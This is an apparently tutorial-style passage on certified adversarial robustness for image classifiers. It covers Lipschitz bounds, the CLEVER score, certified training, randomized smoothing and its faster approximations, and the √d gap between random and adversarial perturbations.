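### Why multiplying layer norms is loose

The product assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

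Dirksen and colleagues studied the true Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks with random weights, like those at the start of training. With their choice of weights, a wide square layer has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so ten such layers multiply the bound by about 33,000. They proved that the true constant grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the depth if the network is wide enough and has no biases. At that rate, adding ten layers to a network with one hidden layer less than doubles the constant. Training changes the weights, so the result does not carry over directly to trained networks, but it suggests how much the product of spectral norms can overestimate the true constant.

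### Networks built with a small Lipschitz constant

The product is exact for a stack of orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and preserve its length. No direction is stretched more than any other, so it does not matter how the layers line up. The first layer of the two-neuron network is a reflection multiplied by √2, which is partly why the product was exact in ℓ2.

Many certified networks therefore consist of layers that never increase ℓ2 distances, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues group the methods by how they impose this limit. One group adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix, where W is a layer's weight matrix. The penalty brings the layers close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee that they are orthogonal. Another group computes W from unrestricted parameters, using a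 formula whose result always satisfies the limit. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ, so ordinary training can adjust θ freely.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead moves W along the set of orthogonal matrices at every training step. Small numerical errors build up, so it resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data. The network mixes neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some values one position sideways, up or down, which preserves lengths. It also replaces the ReLU with an absolute value on some coordinates. The design scales to two billion parameters, far more than any network in the 2026 verification competition.

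The certificate is also proportional to the margin, so a small Lipschitz constant is not enough. Brau and colleagues warn that a network trained without regard to the margin may give certificates that are correct but close to 0. The training loss therefore usually requires a margin of at least √2·ε on each training image, where ε is the radius to be certified.

These methods do not cover every architecture. The attention layers in transformers multiply functions of the input together, and the result can change at an unlimited rate. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

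### The CLEVER score

For an ordinary large network, the product is too loose to be useful and exact computation is infeasible. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating the local Lipschitz constant from samples. Their CLEVER score takes random points in a ball around the input and computes the slope of the margin at each one. They used 500 batches of 1,024 points and kept the steepest slope in each batch. Extreme value theory describes the distributions that such maxima can follow. The method fits one with a finite upper limit to the 500 values, takes that limit as its estimate of the constant, and divides the margin by it.

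If the estimated Lipschitz constant were correct, the score would be a certified radius. But sampling can miss a small region where the margin falls much faster, and a good fit to the sampled slopes doesn't rule out steeper slopes elsewhere. When sampling misses such a region, the estimate is too small, which makes the score too large.

This happened in some of Weng and colleagues' own results. They compared the score with the attack radius on 100 images for each of three ImageNet classifiers. A lower bound can never exceed the attack radius, but for Inception-v3 the ℓ2 score exceeded it on 15% to 25% of images, depending on which wrong label the attack aimed for. The figure was at most 4% for the other two networks. In ℓ∞, the score never exceeded the attack radius, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the score was a valid lower bound.

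Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking means that a network's slopes are uninformative, for instance because the network rounds its input. Rounding keeps the scores constant between steps, so almost every sampled slope is 0. CLEVER would then return the largest value it allows, however close the decision boundary was.

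*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER samples many points and uses the raw scores, so it is likely to avoid masking that affects only a small region. The paper accepts that rounding is still a concern. This reply makes CLEVER more plausible as an estimate, but CLEVER still doesn't provide a certificate.

Even when a method's theorem is valid, its code can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. Many programs compute spectral norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler and colleagues that found exploitable flaws in the published code of one Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance.

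### A weak proof or a fragile network

A certified radius can be small because the boundary is close or because the bound is loose, and the radius alone does not show which. An attack can help distinguish the two cases, because an adversarial example just outside the certified radius shows that the certificate is nearly tight. If the closest adversarial example the attack finds is much further away, either explanation is still possible.

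The table uses results from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) to compare networks from adversarial training with networks from certified training, which optimises the provable bound. All are CIFAR-10 networks with the same seven-layer architecture, and ε is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The certified figures are for the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds of verification per image.

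| Training | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Certified | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, the adversarially trained network resists a strong set of attacks on about 73% of images, but the verifier can prove only 1.2% safe. The network's true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between these figures, so the low certified accuracy is very poor evidence that it is fragile. For the network with certified training at 8/255, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by only about one percentage point, so a better verifier would hardly raise the certified accuracy.

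### Training the network so that the proof succeeds

Certified training puts the bound inside the training loss. Gowal and colleagues used intervals to compute, for each training image, a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of every other class, then applied the usual loss to these worst-case scores. Training normally starts with ε at 0 and increases it gradually, because the bounds on an untrained network are too loose to be useful. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a variant that mixes in tighter bounds from linear relaxation during this early stage.

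The training moves the boundary away from the training images and also tightens the bound. It can do this by removing cancellations like the one in the two-neuron network, whose interval bound was loose because x₂ entered the neurons with opposite signs. A network with margin 2 − 2·ReLU(x₁) has no such cancellation. Intervals give it a lowest margin of 2 − 2ε within ε of the origin, which certifies the exact ℓ∞ radius of 1.

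The simpler network is easier to certify but less flexible. Its boundary is the straight line x₁ = 1, so it must give the point (0, 3) the same label as the origin, while the original network gives them different labels. If the labels should differ, the change has introduced an error. Certified training restricts large networks in a similar way, which lowers their accuracy on unperturbed images.

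One might expect tighter bounds to reduce this cost, but De Palma reports that the loosest bounds, intervals, have worked best in training. The usual explanation is that the interval loss changes more smoothly as the weights change, which makes it easier to minimise. Many recent methods therefore combine intervals with attacks:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss at an adversarial example) + α · (interval loss)

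The attack term underestimates the worst case and the interval term overestimates it. After training, a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN certifies robustness, so the network doesn't have to be simple enough to certify with intervals alone. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α decreased, accuracy on unperturbed images rose steadily. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the interval term was too weak to keep the network verifiable.

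Melis and colleagues, like De Palma, also train the new network to imitate the outputs or internal values of a teacher, which is an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues' method reached 79.2% accuracy and 65.1% certified accuracy, compared with 67.5% and 56.0% for training on intervals alone, so part of the earlier loss of accuracy was avoidable. Their teacher had an accuracy of 88.7%, which leaves a gap of 9.5 percentage points. At 8/255 the gap is about 20 points.

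Nurlanov and colleagues attribute some of the loss of accuracy to using one ε for all training images, including those close to the decision boundary. Their method starts from the radius that the current network can already certify for each image and tries to increase it. On CIFAR-10 networks with 75% accuracy, this doubled the average certified radius.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

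The table lists some of the best recent results with deterministic proofs. The next section covers randomized smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
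| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

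Melis and colleagues developed AD-CERT and also report the SortNet figures, while De Palma developed CC-Dist. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network reached 66.0% in the 2026 competition's tests, slightly higher than AD-CERT's result. SortNet, an older design with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and no ReLUs, still leads at 8/255, where AD-CERT certifies 35.8%. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

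The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rows are not comparable because they allow different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, about three times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The higher certified accuracies in ℓ2 are therefore for much smaller perturbations when the change is spread over the whole image, although the ℓ2 ball also allows a single number to change by 36 brightness levels, compared with 2 in the ℓ∞ ball.

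The training data also matter. Hu and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks in the table on additional images from a generative model. Without those images, their best CIFAR-10 result at 36/255 was 73.2%, from a network half the size. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5% in certified accuracy from doubling the CIFAR-10 training set, so each further gain of that size would require doubling the data again.

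On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two radii, both with two billion parameters. The network for a radius of 1 is 41.0% accurate on unperturbed photographs, 16 points below the network for 36/255, so a larger guarantee again comes with lower accuracy. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, was 70.6% accurate in Weng and colleagues' 2018 experiments, but had no certificate.

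## Randomized smoothing: a guarantee computed from random noise

The certificates described so far come from a network's weights, so they depend on its architecture and become looser or slower as the network grows. Randomized smoothing uses only the labels the network returns. It adds random noise to the input many times, counts the labels, and calculates a certified radius from the counts. On a photograph, the noise vector is often more than a hundred times longer than the certified radius.

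Lecuyer and colleagues first used randomized smoothing as a certified defence, with a proof based on differential privacy, a theory of protecting personal data. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then derived the largest radius that can be certified from the label probabilities at the input.

### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier f can be any function that returns a label. The noise ε is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in each coordinate independently. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under this noise:

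g(x) = the class c with the highest P[ f(x + ε) = c ]

Let pA be the probability of the most common label at x and pB the probability of the second most common. Cohen and colleagues' theorem is that g gives the same label at every point within an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.64. If the mistakes are spread over several classes, so that pB is 0.05, R rises to 0.73. The formula still holds with a lower bound in place of pA and an upper bound in place of pB.

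### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

Suppose first that there are only two labels, A and B. An adversary moves the input from x to x + δ, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know only that f gives label A to a fraction pA of the old cloud. We need the lowest fraction of the new cloud that f could label A.

To make this fraction as low as possible, f should give label B to the points that the move makes much more likely. At the point x + z, the new probability density divided by the old one is

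exp( (2 z·δ − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on z·δ, which measures how far the point lies in the direction of the move. The B region can contain at most 1 − pA of the old cloud. Within that limit, it contains the most of the new cloud when it consists of the points furthest along δ, that is, all points beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other B region with the same probability under the old cloud replaces some of these points with ones that have a lower ratio. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best test for telling two distributions apart, rests on the same argument.

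For A to have probability pA in the old cloud, the flat boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The adversary's move brings the input closer by ‖δ‖, so the probability of A falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). The theorem's formula gives the same radius when pB = 1 − pA, because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

With more than two labels, by the same reasoning, the probability of the second label can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). R is the value of ‖δ‖ at which this bound equals the lowest possible probability of A.

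A linear base classifier has this flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing doesn't change its labels and that R equals its true worst-case radius. For other base classifiers, R is usually smaller than the true worst-case radius of g. When they attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%.

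The theorem can also be read as a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues cite later proofs that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed label probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This bound depends only on the noise level, so computing it doesn't require multiplying layer norms. The function equals Φ⁻¹(pA) at x and 0 where the probability is one half, so dividing Φ⁻¹(pA) by 1/σ gives the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA).

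The radius is the largest that can be certified from the label probabilities at x alone. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* also uses certificates at nearby points. If a point x₂ has the same label as x and a certified radius r₂, then x has a certified radius of at least r₂ − ‖x₂ − x‖. This doesn't help with a flat boundary, because moving directly away from it increases the radius by exactly the distance moved. On TinyImageNet, the method improved the radius for more than 80% of images, by about 5% on average.

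### Estimating the probability by sampling

For a neural network, no one can calculate pA exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run 100 noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and take the most common label as the guess for A.
2. Run 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on pA from the count, with a failure probability of 0.1%.
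4. If the bound is above one half, return label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new samples because the label that was most frequent in the first count may have been so partly by chance. The calculation uses 1 − pA as the upper bound on pB, so it doesn't need to estimate the other labels' probabilities separately.

The confidence bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is valid for any sample size. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get label A, the bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius is 2.29σ. If pA were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ, so the uncertainty reduces the radius by less than 2%.

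The 0.1% failure probability comes from the random noise and applies to every input, however unusual. Certifying 50,000 images would therefore produce at most 50 wrong certificates on average.

Using the smoothed classifier also requires sampling, though far less of it. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds for each prediction and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An adversary can make the program abstain without changing g's label, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie.

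### The ceiling on the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, a finite sample can't show that pA is 1. The chance that n copies all get label A is pA to the power n. With a failure probability of α, the lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius the procedure can return is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.1%:

| Samples, all with the same label | Lower bound on pA | Largest certified radius |
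|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Going from 100,000 samples to a million raises the largest radius that can be certified by only 14%. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to increase σ, but more noise hides more of the image and lowers accuracy.

The base classifier also has to work on noisy images, so training normally adds noise of the same size. Without such training the theorem still holds, but the certificates are almost useless. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier classified 63.4% of test images correctly with a positive certified radius when the base network had trained on noisy images, and only 8.4% when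 it hadn't. On ImageNet, the figures were 56.5% and 0.4%.

### ImageNet results in 2019 and 2026

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and tested it on 500 images.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
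| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

Their summary also lists a certified accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.5. If they used their usual 100,000 samples, this σ must be a misprint, because the largest radius they could certify with it is 1.91.

Certifying each image took 110 seconds on one graphics card. At this speed, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026, *RRISE*).

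Recent systems certify more images at these radii. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for a base classifier that removes noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then applies a large vision transformer. Lin and colleagues tested UCAN, a 2025 method with asymmetric noise, and an ensemble of several networks. All three systems in the table use σ = 0.5.

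| Smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model and transformer | 51.6% | Not reported |
| Ensemble | 50.1% | 39.6% |
| UCAN | 58.9% | 50.1% |

UCAN's noise does not have the same form as the noise in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, so its radius comes from a different formula.

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter network from the previous section, has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, while even the 2019 smoothed classifier reached 37%. At a radius of about 0.14, LipNeXt reaches 41.2%, compared with 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet-50 in Zargarbashi and colleagues' tests. However, LipNeXt's proofs are certain and need only one pass through the network, while the smoothed ResNet-50 needed 2,000 passes.

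### The guarantee does not cover the base network

A certified radius from smoothing is a lower bound on the worst-case radius of g, not of f. For example, the two-neuron network from the earlier sections has a worst-case ℓ2 radius of 1 at the origin. With σ = 0.5, about 97.5% of noisy copies keep the original label, so smoothing certifies a radius of 0.98 for g if we know the probability exactly.

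Now suppose the network also gives the wrong label inside a tiny disk of radius 0.01, centred 0.1 from the origin. Its worst-case radius falls from 1 to 0.09. But only about one noisy copy in 5,000 lands in the disk, so the certified radius stays at about 0.98. This certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier, because too few copies land in the disk to change the majority label. Someone who certifies the smoothed classifier but then deploys the base network has no guarantee beyond 0.09.

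Smoothing can also move the boundary closer. With σ = 1, more of the noise crosses the slanted parts of the two-neuron network's boundary, so the smoothed label changes at a distance of about 0.85 along the x₁ axis instead of 1. The certified radius falls to 0.80, again a correct bound for g.

### The objection that random samples miss nearby errors

Sutton and colleagues object that random samples almost never reveal a nearby error, so stability under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial examples. This objection appears to count against smoothing, which relies entirely on random samples. The next section covers their theorem and experiments.

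The objection does rule out estimating the base network's worst-case radius by sampling. Suppose a photograph with 150,528 numbers is at a distance of 1 from a flat boundary. A random perturbation of length 10 typically moves it only 0.026 towards or away from the boundary, because nearly all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. Crossing it would take a movement of 39 standard deviations. An evaluator who tried 100,000 such perturbations would almost certainly never see the label change, although an adversarial example exists at a tenth of their length.

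The smoothing certificate can be computed without finding any errors. When 100,000 noisy copies all get label A, the procedure gives only an upper bound of 0.0069% on the total probability of other labels under the noise, with no assumption about where these unseen errors are. The theorem covers the worst case, where they all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction the adversary chooses. Even then, the other labels can't win the vote if the input moves by less than 3.81σ.

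The photograph near the flat boundary also shows how large the noise has to be. With σ = 0.25, a typical noise vector has length 97, and about one sample in 32,000 crosses the boundary. If three of 100,000 samples cross it, the certified radius is 0.91, close to the true distance of 1. This radius also holds for the base classifier here, but only because a linear classifier and its smoothed version give the same labels. For a neural network, the objection still applies if someone treats the certificate as a statement about the base network.

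### Weak guarantees in ℓ∞

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, if we know only the label probabilities at x, Gaussian smoothing can certify exactly an ℓ2 ball of perturbations. Any ℓ∞ ball it certifies must therefore fit inside that ℓ2 ball. Changing each of the d numbers in x by t gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length t√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R certifies an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026, about two thirds of one brightness level. Certifying 8/255, a common target in ℓ∞ research, would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range of a pixel, and no classifier could recognise much in an image with that much noise.

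The problem is smaller for small images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.43. In Lin and colleagues' tests with σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing certified 51.8% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 41.4% at 0.5. Both are well below the 65.1% that AD-CERT, a certified training method from the previous section, reaches at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

Higher resolution doesn't always make the ℓ∞ radius smaller. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, since averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging each 2×2 block halves the noise, so σ can double. Both R and √d then double, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. This argument doesn't give a way to increase the radius.

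Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give natural guarantees in other norms. Lin and colleagues describe the ℓ∞ radii as inherently small and cite a 2020 paper by Blum and colleagues, *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*.

### Reducing the number of samples

The simplest way to save computation is to use fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. The loss depends on pA. If 90% of copies get label A, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 lowers the radius by about 12%. If all copies get label A, the loss is 35%, as the ceilings show. The guarantee still holds for each input at the same confidence level.

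Three methods from 2026 replace most or all of the sampling at test time, and their guarantees differ from the original guarantee in important ways.

**Laplace-bridged smoothing.** Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a calculation that uses the network's derivatives at the clean image to approximate how noise would change the scores. They then approximate the resulting label probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, and quickly draw 100,000 samples from it. They use the resulting count in the usual confidence bound and radius formula. On CIFAR-10 this takes 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, it is up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

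The confidence bound covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise, so the output for each input only looks like a certificate. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one part of the error, the step from Gaussian scores to the Dirichlet distribution, when the scores vary little, but they don't subtract this error from the radius. They also assume that the network is nearly linear over the range of the noise, although a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 has a length of 28 when σ = 0.5.

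Their own results suggest that the error is very large. For networks trained without noise, the method gives a certified accuracy of 75.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1. With σ = 0.5, this radius requires the correct label to have a probability of at least 97.7% under noise. If 75.2% of images met this requirement, ordinary sampling would easily confirm a positive radius for nearly all of them, but it did so for only 8.4%. Most of the reported radii therefore can't be valid for the smoothed classifier in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, either for each input or on average.

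In **RRISE**, Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to take a clean image and predict the label probabilities under noise. To produce the training targets, they run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the original classifier once. They then compare the surrogate's predictions with sampled probabilities on a separate set of images and choose a safety offset large enough to cover the difference for most of them. For a new image, the program runs the surrogate once, subtracts the offset from its highest probability and applies the usual formula.

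The radius is guaranteed to be valid with a stated probability for a new image drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, so the guarantee holds on average over images. In ordinary smoothing, a failure comes from unlucky noise, and a new run would probably correct it. The surrogate gives the same answer every time, so repeating the calculation can't correct a radius that is too large for some image.

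Park and colleagues' main results allow a failure probability of 25%, compared with 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' work. At 25%, RRISE certified 70.3% of CIFAR-10 test images with the correct label, and ordinary smoothing with 10,000 samples certified 70.9%. RRISE requires initial sampling and training, so it saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

The calibration also assumes that nobody has tampered with the new image. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network without a certificate, so an adversary can choose a perturbation that misleads it. The surrogate's label may change within the certified ball even if the smoothed classifier keeps the same label throughout.

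**Proxy certificates.** Zargarbashi and colleagues' method, ProxC, covers perturbed inputs. It chooses the label by a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, then runs one more noisy copy and approves the label if that copy's score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run ordinary smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and check how often the single-copy test approves an image that ordinary smoothing rejects.

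The method also uses the smoothing theorem to allow for an adversary. It guarantees that, for at most 5% of inputs, the adversary changes the label and the test still approves it. A perturbation of length r can raise an approval probability, so the rate on clean images must not exceed Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and 0.4% for r = 0.5. For r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, which is too small to establish with 500 images, so the method certifies nothing.

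On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ProxC used 51 passes per image instead of 2,000. Its certified accuracy was 48.5% at a radius of 0.14, compared with 56.1% for ordinary smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, it was 28.0%, compared with 47.6%.

The 5% limit is an average over all inputs, including those the test rejects. At a radius of 0.5, the test approves 29% of images, so up to 17% of its approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The measured error rates were much lower than 5%, at 0.26% of all images for this radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed 5% for some classes. They suggest using the test where occasional errors are acceptable, such as in auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

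## Why the nearest error is much closer than random noise suggests

Random noise usually has to be many times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation before it changes the label a neural network assigns. Linear classifiers have this gap too, and for them the ratio of the two lengths grows as the square root of d, the number of input coordinates. How closely a neural network follows the same rule depends on the shape of its decision boundary.

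### The factor of √d

For a linear classifier in ℓ2, the directional radius along a unit vector u is R/cos θ, where R is the worst-case radius and θ is the angle between u and the shortest path to the boundary. That path is normal to the boundary, so cos θ equals u₁, the component of u along the normal.

If u is a random unit vector in d dimensions, the squares of its components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The component along the normal to the boundary is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and the path to the boundary along u is about √d times longer than the shortest one.

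The same thing happens when every input changes by a fixed amount. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and all its weights are 1. An adversary who raises every input by 0.01 raises the score by about 31. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.55. The ratio is √3,072, or about 55.

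In high dimension, √d·u₁ is almost exactly standard Gaussian. The median absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable is 0.674, so the median distance to the boundary along a random line, in either direction, is √d/0.674 = 55.4/0.674 ≈ 82 times R. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate also has standard deviation σ along the normal. It changes the label 1% of the time when R is 2.33σ, and its norm of about σ√d is then 24 times R.

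The table gives the typical radius for other fractions, as a multiple of the worst-case radius.

| Share of noise vectors that change the label | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 126 |
| 1% | 24 | 167 |
| 10% | 43 | 303 |
| 25% | 82 | 575 |
| 50% | infinite | infinite |

The 25% row matches the median along a line because a line meets the boundary on only one side. A claim that noise must be "50 times larger" than an adversarial perturbation therefore means little unless the fraction is also given.

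### An adversary restricted to a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied semi-random noise, which lies between random noise and an unrestricted adversary. They draw a random m-dimensional subspace, and the adversary picks the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. The adversary can use any direction when m = d, but can only choose how far to move along a random line when m = 1.

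For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation in the subspace points along the projection of the boundary's unit normal onto the subspace. The squared length of this projection averages m/d, so the perturbation has a length of about √(d/m)·R. Fawzi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form. With two classes and a subspace of at least 250 dimensions, they show that the length is within about 15% of √(d/m)·R with probability at least 90%. For a one-dimensional subspace, the bounds have to be much wider because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary.

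Because of the square root, an adversary restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too small to see in a photograph. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with d/m = 228. A combination of these words changed a photograph's label without visibly changing the photograph. The subspace wasn't random, but the result suggests that the rule also applies roughly to some structured subspaces.

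In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the scaling with projected gradient descent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They restricted the attack to random m-dimensional subspaces, including sets of randomly chosen pixel values, and measured how often it succeeded at each perturbation size. In ℓ2, the curves for different m nearly coincided after they multiplied the perturbation size by √(m/d). In ℓ∞, the factor was m/d. An adversary who controls 1% of the pixel values therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times as large in ℓ2, and about 100 times as large in ℓ∞, as one who controls them all.

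Both factors follow if the classifier is linear. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel value the adversary controls can add its full share to the change in score, so the total change is proportional to m. Under an ℓ2 limit, an adversary who controls fewer values can change each one more, which partly offsets the loss. All the networks had ordinary training, and success rates also depend on how well the attack works. Still, the agreement with the linear case is strong evidence that these networks behave almost linearly over the distances tested.

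### How flat the boundary has to be

Random noise moves the input a long way sideways, parallel to the boundary, so even a slight bend in the boundary can matter. Suppose the boundary curves towards the input like the inside of a sphere of radius q. At a sideways distance t from the nearest point, the boundary is about t²/(2q) closer to the input's side than a flat one would be. In a random m-dimensional subspace, t is about √(d/m)·R, so this shift is about (d/m)·R²/(2q). The flat approximation is good only if the shift is small compared with R, which requires q to be much larger than (d/m)·R.

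Fawzi and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. They do this on both sides and take the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. The curvature κ is 1 divided by that radius, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. Their condition is

κ·R ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d)

where ζ depends on m and the allowed failure probability, and approaches 1 for large m. Under this condition, the √(d/m) rule holds for a curved boundary with slightly wider bounds.

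For a photograph with 150,528 numbers and m/d = 1/100, the theorem holds with 80% probability if every touching ball has a radius of at least about 550R. For a single random line through a CIFAR-10 image, ζ is about 1,090 and the required radius is 17 million R. No one has shown that a trained network meets such a condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √d rule may still hold for single directions, but this theorem gives little reason to expect it.

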